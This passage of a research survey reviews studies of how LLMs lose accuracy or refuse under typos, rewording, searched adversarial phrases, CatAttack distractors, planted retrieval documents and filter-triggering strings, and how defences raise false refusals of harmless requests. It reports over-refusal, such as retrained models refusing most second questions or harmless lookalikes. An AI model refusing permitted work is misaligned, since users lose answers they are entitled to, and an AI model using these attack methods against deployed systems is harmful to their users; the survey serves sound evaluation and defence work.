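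*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of typing errors on a still newer model, GPT-5.4. The questions came from four benchmarks in reading, common sense and school mathematics. In each question, 10% of the words contained one error, either a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key or two adjacent characters swapped. With neighbouring-key errors, the model's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when it answered without reasoning first, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when it reasoned at length. Swapped characters lowered the scores by 5.0 and 8.7 percentage points respectively.

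Reasoning surprisingly made things worse, but this result needs confirmation. The test of GPT-5.4 had only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance could explain part of the gap between the two modes. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under the most harmful spelling and spacing changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

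Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to how models split text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelt one breaks into unusual fragments, which receive much of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each token when computing the next). Inserting "um" or "you know" lengthened prompts without breaking up any words and had almost no effect.

Some of the errors also changed the question. If a typing error turns 14 apples into 41, the old answer is wrong, and no reader could recover the original number. Among school mathematics questions that four smaller models had answered correctly, swapping characters made the answer wrong 77% of the time when the swap affected a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. The losses in mathematics therefore come partly from a real weakness in the models and partly from questions that nobody could have answered as intended.

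The location of the errors also mattered. In another test of those four models, damaging the sentences needed for the answer lowered scores by 21.0 points, while equal damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. A saboteur would therefore probably achieve little by misspelling a toaster's marketing blurb. A wrong digit in the return period is a false statement, and it would mislead people too.

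Cleaning up the text first did not reliably help. On Llama 3.1 8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost performance in one condition and reduced performance further in others. When the model repaired the text itself, its accuracy on one reading benchmark dropped from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on.

Format changes that go beyond punctuation can still make a recent model much less accurate. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when given the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples. The right answer was "yes" for only about half of them. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it said "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 143 of 154 questions right. This result conflicts with the finding in *PromptRobust* that examples make prompts more robust.

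### Average loss and worst-case loss

Studies of prompt sensitivity report several different quantities under similar names. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under wording j, and 0 if it does not. Then there are at least three ways to summarise the results:

- Average accuracy is the mean of Yᵢⱼ over all questions and all wordings.
- Accuracy under the worst single wording is minⱼ (meanᵢ Yᵢⱼ), which applies one wording to every question.
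- Accuracy under the worst wording of each question is meanᵢ (minⱼ Yᵢⱼ), which allows a different wording every time.

A model's average accuracy across wordings, its accuracy on the worst single wording, and the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording can differ widely. Suppose two models each average 90% on 100 questions, with every question asked in 11 wordings. The first always fails the same 10 questions, so all three figures are 90%. The second has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it is asked a question. It would score about 85% on its worst wording, but it would answer only about 31% (0.9¹¹) of the questions correctly in all 11 wordings.

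Real models fall somewhere in between. In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, Gemma 2 answered 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with others. Choosing the worst prompt for each question instead of the best would lower its score by 14 points on that sample, even though its average accuracy varied by only about half a point from one prompt to another.

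Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how well models perform with the worst wording of each request. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a set of realistic user queries, and checked by hand that these were fluent and kept the meaning. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average, 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. Strict matching cannot explain this gap because the replies were free text, but some of it is probably noise in the replies and the judging.

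For an ordinary user, the model's average performance across wordings matters most. Someone who types a question doesn't know which wording suits the model and isn't especially likely to choose the worst one. An operator should care about the worst wording, since a poor choice in the system prompt affects every customer. But the operator can test several versions and discard the bad ones.

The worst wording matters to an adversary only if the adversary can find it and give it to the model. Cao and colleagues found it hard to identify in advance. The three Llama models they tested shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the overlap was close to zero. They could not reliably predict the worst wording from the model's internal states or from the probability the model assigned to the text. An attacker would therefore have to try many wordings on the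 target or on a close copy of it. Phrases found through such a search are a stronger attack than accidental typing errors.

Access also limits the attacker. Customers of the shop would mostly harm themselves, and a supplier can choose the wording of a listing but not how customers ask about it. An employee who could edit the system prompt would do more damage by changing its instructions than by wording them badly. But an attacker can combine changes. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45%.

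### From small and old models to current ones

Layout has large effects mostly on small or old models. Seleznyov and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues, using different methods, both found much smaller effects in large commercial models. A figure such as Vicuna's 69% is little guide to how a product built on a recent commercial model will behave, but it may still be relevant to a firm that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers.

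Training small models to ignore differences in wording has had limited success. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on many versions of each task. With every method they tried, a gap of 40% to 57% remained between scores on the best and worst prompts. The simplest effective method, which used one prompt version per training step, raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's worst-prompt score from 0.21 to 0.36. But their main score measures how many words a reply shares with the expected answer, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies to the size of the gap.

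Damage from typing errors carries over better from one model to another. The two commercial models in the *Brittlebench* results lost about as much to bad spelling and spacing as far smaller models did, and GPT-5.4 lost roughly as much to neighbouring-key errors as GPT-4o. Size seems to help with some errors. In tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B lost only about one point to neighbouring-key errors, but 13 points on school mathematics when characters swapped places.

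For worst-case wording the evidence on recent models is indirect. Cao and colleagues tested only Llama 2, early Gemma and Mistral models and the ChatGPT of late 2023, and none of the newer studies repeats their measurement. *Brittlebench* gives a rough idea, because it splits the variation in correctness into two parts,

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item comes from some questions being harder than others and V_prompt from the same question coming out right in one version and wrong in another. If q is the share of versions in which the model gets a question right, V_prompt is the average of q(1 − q) over the questions. For the commercial models V_prompt made up more than about 25% of the total.

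If such a model is right 80% of the time, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and V_prompt is at least 0.04. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 0.25, the model must have answered at least 0.04 / 0.25 = 16% of the questions correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each version ran only once.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these tests, and its results come from short, single questions with artificial errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude long documents and agents. An agent might notice a garbled word and look it up, or it might act on a misread number before anyone checks. Accuracy on short questions is a poor guide to which happens more often.

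## Short added phrases that lower accuracy

An attacker who can't alter a request may still be able to add text to it. The added text can lower a model's accuracy even if it contains no instructions or false statements. For example, a remark that a person would ignore can change a model's answer when it appears at the end of a math problem. In published tests, the drop in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's score, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the text.

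### One phrase for every request

The largest accuracy losses come from a study at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) added one fixed phrase per model, found by automated search, to every request and measured how much worse the model did.

They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. For every question, they added the same phrase to the end of the user's message. They had used no benchmark data in the search for phrases, so the phrases were not tuned for these tasks.

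The models lost 40.2 percentage points on average, or about 65% of their clean scores. Scores fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The average loss was largest on the ARC science questions (62.4 points) and smallest on MATH-500 (25.0 points). Clean scores were also lower on MATH-500, though, and the relative loss there was about the same as on the other benchmarks.

| Model | Average loss (points) | Most common failures among the spoilt answers |
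|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.5 | Very short replies (88.0%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.9 | Replies in the wrong format (62.8%), very short replies (36.4%) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.9 | Long replies that wandered off the task (96.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | Wrong answers in the proper form (61.2%) |

Simpler changes did much less damage to the same models. Ordinary changes of wording, spelling and layout lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and hand-written distractions, such as instructions about length or caution, lowered it by 12.1. The comparison gave the simpler changes an advantage, because Wu and colleagues counted whichever of them was most harmful for each model and benchmark but kept their own phrase the same throughout.

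The average for hand-written distractions is rather misleading, because four of the nine benchmarks account for about 90% of it. Scores fell by 34.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.4 on the MMLU knowledge test. So anyone can lower a small model's score on some tasks with a few plain words, while the searched phrases worked on nearly all tasks.

The 40.2-point loss came from the most damaging of six versions of the search. The other five produced average losses of between 11.6 and 30.3 points. Across all 24 combinations of model and version, losses ranged from 1.1 to 66.5 points. Every phrase lowered accuracy, which suggests that the weakness is real, but someone repeating the search could easily get half the 40.2-point loss or less. An older search method, designed for jailbreaking, lowered the same models' accuracy by 24.3 points.

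### How the models failed

Three reviewers sorted 1,000 of the spoilt answers, 250 from each model, into six kinds of failure. They didn't know which model had written an answer or which added phrase the model had received, and all three had to agree on each label.

Each model failed mostly in one or two ways, which differed between models. In the terms of the NIST taxonomy, Qwen and Mistral mainly lost availability, because a user who gets a fragment or a rambling response has no usable answer. Llama mainly lost integrity. It lost the fewest points, but if the reviewed answers are representative, about 12 of the 20.5 points it lost came from wrong answers that looked normal. These are probably the worst failures in the study for a user.

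Gemma's loss of accuracy may be overstated, because some replies in the wrong format may contain the right answer. Hua and colleagues found the same scoring problem in tests of rewording.

### From the laboratory to a product

The search needed the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. Anyone can read these from a model running on their own computer, but outsiders often can't get them in full from a commercial service. Wu and colleagues leave models with restricted access as an open question. They tested four models, all from 2024, and no deployed service, so the results don't show how a product's filters would treat the phrases.

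An attacker would also need a way to get the phrase into someone else's prompt. The researchers always put the phrase in the user's message, and a customer of the kitchen shop who typed it there would make only their own answers less accurate. A supplier could put a phrase in a toaster's listing, but a listing is surrounded by other text and carries a different role tag, and the study didn't test that. The phrase doesn't have to come at the end of the message. When the researchers repeated the search for phrases placed at the start or at a random point, accuracy fell by 25.1 and 27.3 points.

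An organisation would be most exposed if it ran a small open-weight model without modification and let outsiders' text into the user's message. An attacker could download the same model and take as long as they liked to search for a phrase. Such systems surely exist, and some may be military. This is the best available evidence for the half of de Caro's proposal that concerns prompts, although it comes from the side he wanted to attack. Wu and colleagues present the work as an aid to detection and say they will share the phrases only with vetted researchers.

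### CatAttack

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their attack, CatAttack, adds text to a mathematics problem without changing the problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers ran an automated search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested the text it found on DeepSeek R1.

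V3 could solve 1,618 of the 2,000 starting problems. For 574 of these (35%), the search found an addition that made V3 fail. R1 then got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong (20%). When people checked R1's failures, only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of that group. This leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, about a tenth of the 574 altered problems that V3 failed.

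The researchers chose three sentences from these that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a particular number as the answer. They added each one to 225 problems and ran each version several times on R1 and on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the rate without an addition.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
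|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row became the news. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that simple phrases like the one about cats triple the error rates of advanced reasoning models. R1's rate did rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's reached 8.0%. But the last row counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three chances to slip. If R1 has an independent 1.5% chance of error each time it tries a problem, then three tries with nothing added would produce at least one error in

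1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

of cases. The same sum for the smaller model gives about 8.2%. Real errors bunch together on the hard problems, so the true figures for three plain tries would be lower than this. Still, unless the baseline already allows for the extra tries, much of the tripling may come from the way the failures were counted.

The rows for single sentences are fairer comparisons and show smaller effects. The fact about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate from 1.5% to about 3%, or three or four more failures on 225 problems.

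That question is also not quite irrelevant, since a student might take it as a hint from the teacher. In one example, R1 correctly found that a triangle's side was 61. With the suggestion added, it reached a contradiction and then gave the suggested number, on the grounds that it seemed to be the expected answer.

SafetyNews, a New Zealand trade publication, reports wider tests on DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, in which CatAttack raised the odds of a wrong answer by as much as 700%. A percentage like this means little without the starting error rate, since a 700% increase from 0.5% would still leave the model right 96% of the time. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Rajeev and colleagues reported longer replies but no error rates.

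### Are the irrelevant sentences irrelevant?

There appears to be no published repeat of CatAttack on models from 2026. The closest is a repeat of an older Apple experiment. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave models school mathematics problems with an added clause that was meant to make no difference. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and they argued that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) places the experiment in a line of similar ones going back to 2023.

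*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. At first, scores fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and judged only 117 to be so. On the problems with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

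For example, in a problem about how many points a basketball player scored, one rejected clause added that three of the baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three, so a sensible person might well change the total.

The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But in its own tests, the 2024 version of GPT-4o also did well once the ambiguous clauses were gone, so the problem may have been in the questions from the start. This evidence is limited, because two models that checked the clauses often gave different answers about which were irrelevant, and a sample of 117 questions could easily miss a loss of three or four points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* raises a similar doubt about another part of the Apple study. It re-analysed 20 open-weight models and found that the drops in accuracy when only names and numbers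 changed were often statistically weak.

Small models do seem to have trouble with distracting details. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to mathematics problems in Bengali, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Details about people or things related to the subject of the question lowered accuracy the most. These are also the details most likely to be ambiguous, so some of this loss may have the same cause as the loss Apple reported.

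*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured how much attention a small reasoning model gave to an irrelevant sentence as it wrote its answer. The model attended to the sentence much more strongly when its answer was wrong. The sentence may have misled the model, but a model might also spread its attention more widely when it is already failing to solve a problem.

### Whether a phrase works on other models

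An attacker who can't run the target model would need a phrase that was found on another model and still works on the target. Wu and colleagues didn't try any phrase on a second model. They use "transfer" to mean a phrase's effect on new questions and tasks.

The best-known negative result concerns jailbreaking. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) took nonsense strings that a search had optimised to make one model answer harmful requests, and tested them on other models. Across 13 open-weight models, the strings transferred inconsistently. Those found on Vicuna and Guanaco models had no effect on Llama 2 7B, and strings didn't reliably transfer even between Llama 2 7B and 13B. Some strings did transfer, for instance to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but few worked on GPT-4. Models trained on people's preferences between replies resisted the strings much better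 than models trained only on examples of good replies.

Meade and colleagues tested only one search method, and they stress that they don't claim transferable strings are impossible. Their result may also be a poor guide to how well phrases that lower accuracy transfer. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, but no comparable training protects its accuracy. This suggests that such phrases should transfer more easily than jailbreaks.

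Research on older systems offers some support for this. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which introduced the idea of one phrase for all inputs, found that phrases made for one reading-comprehension system had some effect on others. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases found on one program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative lowered the accuracy of a different program by 14% to 51%. But each of those systems did one narrow job. When Wu and colleagues applied the 2019 method to their four chat models, the average score rose by 0.4 points.

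CatAttack tested transfer under favorable conditions, because R1 comes from the same line of models as V3 and the third model learned from R1's outputs. Even so, four-fifths of the additions that had fooled V3 failed on R1. Cao and colleagues likewise found that the wording of a request that lowered performance most differed from one model to the next. Present evidence suggests that an attacker would have to test phrases directly on an unfamiliar commercial model, and the operator might notice.

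### Large losses and small ones

An operator would quickly notice a loss of 40 percentage points. Suppose the shop's assistant normally gets 90% of questions right, and each morning the staff ask it 20 questions to which they know the answers. They investigate if it gets six or more wrong, which happens on about 1% of normal days. If an attack lowers accuracy to 50%, they have a 98% chance of catching it on the first morning. If the attack lowers accuracy by only two points, to 88%, that chance is about 3%. To detect the smaller loss as reliably as the larger one, they would need to ask about 4,500 questions.

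This assumes the test questions also contain the phrase. If the phrase is only in one toaster's listing, the staff won't see its effect unless they ask about that toaster.

The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Anyone can see without an answer key that Qwen's replies have shrunk to almost nothing or that Mistral is rambling, and customers would soon complain. Llama's well-formed wrong answers would take longer to find, as would a rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 3%.

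Irrelevant text, like rewording, can change individual answers while the average stays stable. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. Nobody had searched for words that did harm. They compared accuracy with and without the added text on each question separately, and called the difference Δᵢ for question i. Averaging over N questions gives two different measures:

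Average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

Instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

If a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 90% to 60% while its chance on another rises from 60% to 90%, the average change is zero and the instability is 30 points.

Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, even after correcting for chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average but 26.2 points on the tenth of questions that suffered most. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points on average and 47.3 on its worst tenth. GPT-5.5, the most stable model tested without reasoning, still lost 10.0 points on its worst tenth. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

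An operator who tracks only the overall score would miss these changes. Detecting them requires asking the same questions many times with and without the added text, as Zhang and colleagues did with 20 runs of each. But an attacker would find the changes hard to exploit, because the affected questions were almost entirely different from one model to the next. Answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether they would get worse or better.

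## Inputs that make a system refuse

Some attacks leave the user with no answer. Most operators rely on two kinds of safeguard to refuse certain requests. A safety filter, which is a separate program or model, blocks text that it classifies as harmful. Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests and to admit when it lacks the information to answer. Both safeguards make mistakes. For example, if a customer asks the kitchen shop's assistant how to kill weevils in flour, the filter might misclassify the question as violent and block it. An attacker who can cause such mistakes can deny the service to other people without breaking into the model or crashing it.

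*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives two reasons why refusals might suit an attacker. Unlike a false statement, a refusal contains nothing a suspicious reader can check against the facts, and models refuse often enough that one more refusal looks normal.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A typical filter scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones, which are called false alarms. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, 100 of them harmful, and the staff can choose from three thresholds.

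| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 50%, 0.1% false alarms) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium (catches 78%, 1% false alarms) | 78 | 22 | 999 |
| Low (catches 95%, 5% false alarms) | 95 | 5 | 4,995 |

The middle row borrows its rates from a real system. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. (This system alerts reviewers and doesn't block anything.)

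If p is the share of messages that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of blocked messages that are harmless is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp).

At the medium threshold this comes to 93%, because harmful messages are so rare. Moving to the low threshold would catch 17 more harmful messages and block 3,996 more harmless ones, or 235 for each extra catch. That may be justified if the harmful messages ask for help with a weapon, but perhaps not if they ask for rude poems.

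These rates hold for ordinary messages, but an attacker who can add text to other people's messages may be able to greatly increase the false-alarm rate.

### Setting off a safety filter

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured the effect of an attack that makes a safety filter reject harmless requests. In their scenario, a user's software inserts every request into a stored template before sending it. The attacker can change that template, for instance through a security hole in the software, but cannot alter the server. The researchers used an automated search to look for a short phrase that would make the filter reject any request containing it, while seeming more or less meaningless to a person. The harmless requests included everyday questions, programming, mathematics and logic.

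The table shows the share of harmless requests that each target rejected when the phrase came at the end.

| Target | Attacker can read the target's parameters | Attacker can only send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 96.3% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | not possible | 15.5% |

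When the phrase was placed at a random point in the request, the rejection rate for Llama Guard, Meta's family of open-weight filters, rose from 53.5% in the first version to 83.5% in the third. This suggests that the developers had concentrated on reducing missed attacks, though the study didn't examine how they trained the filters. The phrase caused rejections more often in short requests than in long ones.

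Phrases found on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o reject only 0.7% of requests, compared with 65.8% for Llama Guard 2. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but it isn't a reasoning model, so its size or training seems a more likely explanation. The GPT tests counted the model's own refusals, so they provide little evidence about a separate filter that a company might run in front of its model.

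The researchers tried two published defences, one that randomly alters the request and one that adds protective text to it. Both reduced the number of rejected requests but made the filter unreliable. With either one in place and no attack under way, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones. A simpler remedy is to delete the phrase from the template.

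The attack's main limitation is the access it requires. Someone who can rewrite files on a user's computer can usually do worse than block requests. RAND raised this objection about intruders in military networks. Zhang, Xiong and Mao answer that a changed template is less conspicuous than a crashed program. That is true at first, but a user whose requests nearly all fail will soon look for the cause.

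### Documents that block an answer

An attacker needs much less access to interfere with a system that answers from retrieved documents. Shafran and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add one document to the collection, edit it repeatedly, question the system and read its replies. This attacker doesn't know which models the system uses and can't change anyone else's documents. A restaurant owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary is in roughly this position.

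The experiments used a collection of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and another of 8.8 million web documents, with 100 questions drawn for each. The system normally fetched five documents per question. A question counted as blocked if the system answered it before the attack, correctly or not, and failed to answer it afterwards.

Across settings, one planted document blocked 58% to 72% of questions on Llama 2 7B, 44% to 73% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% to 45% on Mistral 7B. Results for three other small models mostly fell between these. The planted documents contained no instructions. Genuine documents made up most of the model's input, yet it replied that it lacked the information or that answering would be unsafe.

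Each planted document affected only one question and did not appear in the search results for any other. The attacker also had to know the question's exact wording, which is realistic for a standard questionnaire but less so for questions that customers write themselves.

The documents worked poorly on models they were not made for. A document made for one small model blocked at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on eight larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these rates were only a few per cent, which might partly reflect ordinary variation in the replies. When the researchers targeted larger models directly, they blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack can evidently work on larger models, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often.

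The defences differed greatly in how well they worked and in what they cost.

| Defence | Questions blocked | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question before the search | 2% to 16% | 5% to 14% of questions lose their answer, 6% to 10% gain one |
| Fetching ten documents instead of five | 51% instead of 66% (Llama 2 7B), 26% instead of 39% (Vicuna 7B) | Long contexts, which some models can't hold |
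| StruQ (retraining to separate instructions from data) | 25% to 80%, instead of 25% to 60% | Not measured |
| SecAlign (similar, but also trained against bad replies) | 5% to 20%, instead of 25% to 60% | Not measured; may ignore harmless instructions |

StruQ defends against injected instructions, which these documents do not contain. It made the problem worse in eight of nine comparisons, although each comparison used only 20 questions.

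The most effective defence in the study was to check each document's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

The planted documents averaged 291 and the genuine ones 16, so a simple cut-off would have removed nearly all of the planted ones. Shafran and colleagues warned that an attacker might evade the cut-off by writing more natural text.

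They also argue that safer models are easier to block. Llama 2 7B, the most vulnerable of the 7-billion-parameter models they compared, had the best overall score on a trustworthiness benchmark. This is plausible, because a model that declines whenever an answer might be harmful gives an attacker more ways to trigger a refusal. But the comparison covered only three models, and their rankings on other safety benchmarks didn't match how well they resisted blocking.

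### Evasive answers

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, used natural-sounding documents to cause what they call soft failures, in which the system, instead of refusing, gives a fluent, relevant reply that doesn't settle the question. Before the attack, when asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the system answered Bass Lake in California. After it, the system mentioned Bass Lake and two other lakes, said that the records disagreed, and advised the user to consult several sources.

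The attacker again added one document per question and could see only the system's replies. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The researchers kept only questions on which the clean system scored at least 4, and counted a score between 2 and 3.5 as a soft failure. They also made sure the planted document didn't push a genuine one out of the context.

On three small models from 2023, between 80% and 98% of replies became evasive, depending on the model and the type of question. Fewer than 15% were outright refusals. The share of evasive replies varied more among newer small models, from 41% for Qwen3 4B on questions that needed several facts to 100% for Llama 3 8B on financial questions. Four graduate students scored a sample of the replies and largely agreed with the judge.

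These documents carried over to other models much better than the earlier ones. Documents made for Llama 2 7B produced evasive replies to 67% of questions on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two studies used different measures, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. This is probably because the new documents are ordinary prose, which affects most models similarly, while the earlier ones were strings fitted to one model.

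The perplexity check no longer worked. It did little better than chance on general questions, and on financial questions the planted documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones. Rewording the question lowered the rate of evasive replies only from 97% to 91% in one test, and fetching more documents didn't help. Methods that make the model verify its own answer did somewhat better. On general questions, the best one lowered the rate from 91% to 62%, while Self-RAG lowered it to 67% but raised outright refusals from zero to 9%.

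The problem is difficult partly because the model's behaviour is reasonable given what it has read. A careful person would also hedge after reading that the sources conflict. Training models to hedge less would make them overconfident when sources really do conflict, so it is probably better to change how documents are chosen. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues accept that strict control over who can add documents would weaken the attack.

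An operator who monitors only refusals would miss all of this. The kitchen shop's customers would probably blame evasive replies on insufficient product information, as the researchers expect users to do.

### Defences that reject harmless text

Some defences cause the same kind of damage with no attacker present. Developers often retrain a model on examples of attacks and harmless text to make it resist prompt injection. The example attacks tend to look alike, so the model may learn to recognise their appearance instead of their purpose. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

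In these collections, the injected command usually comes after the legitimate request. The researchers therefore put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and scored each separately. With questions from the MMLU benchmark, the models refused the second question at these rates:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.0% | 90.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.3% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

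None of the models refused the first question more than 6% of the time. Llama 3's accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5% after StruQ training. In a sense the training worked, since an extra request at the end of a prompt looks just like an injected command. But people often ask two things at once, and a model trained this way often won't answer the second.

The study's other main result is weaker. According to its abstract, inserting a single word that is common in attacks raises false refusals by up to 50%. But the test compared ordinary harmless prompts with 113 different ones that each contained three such words. False refusals rose by 40 to 50 points only in two external filters, ProtectAI's (from 13.8% to 53.9%) and Lakera's (from 9.1% to 58.5%). To isolate the effect of the words, Li and colleagues then removed them from the 113 prompts. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points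 but Lakera's fell by only 11, so most of Lakera's false refusals on these prompts had some other cause. The retrained models reacted much less to the words, with refusal rates between 0% and 16%.

One suggestion is to add to the training data harmless examples that resemble attacks. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training similarly counted refusals of harmless lookalikes as failures.

Defences against jailbreaking have similar side effects. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences on seven models, though not in every combination. They measured accuracy on 570 exam questions, and false refusals on 500 requests that sound alarming but aren't meant to do harm, such as asking how to kill a mosquito.

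Accuracy often changed little, and GPT-4 gained up to 5 points. The worst case was Llama 2, whose accuracy fell from 31% to 2% when the defence added a protective text to each prompt. Some drops may have come from formatting failures, because an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong.

False refusals rose more consistently. A safety reminder in the prompt raised them from 9% to 22% on GPT-4 and from 8% to 38% on GPT-3.5. On GPT-3.5, the reminder also reduced the success of jailbreaks by up to 80%. Retraining Llama 3 on safety examples raised false refusals from 19% to 95%, and the success rate of jailbreaks, already below 5%, rose by about one point.

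Half of the 500 requests came from a set labelled "controversial", so some of these refusals are defensible. One defence raised Llama 2's refusal rate to 91% through a malfunction. It showed the model an example of a refused request, and Mai and colleagues found that the model was responding to the example instead of to the user. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and weren't designed to run with these defences. The figures are therefore a better guide to the danger of adding a defence to a finished model than to the behaviour of current commercial products.

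### The cost of caution in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they detect one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

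The 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Each false alarm also harms the user less than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the user loses the difference between the two models.

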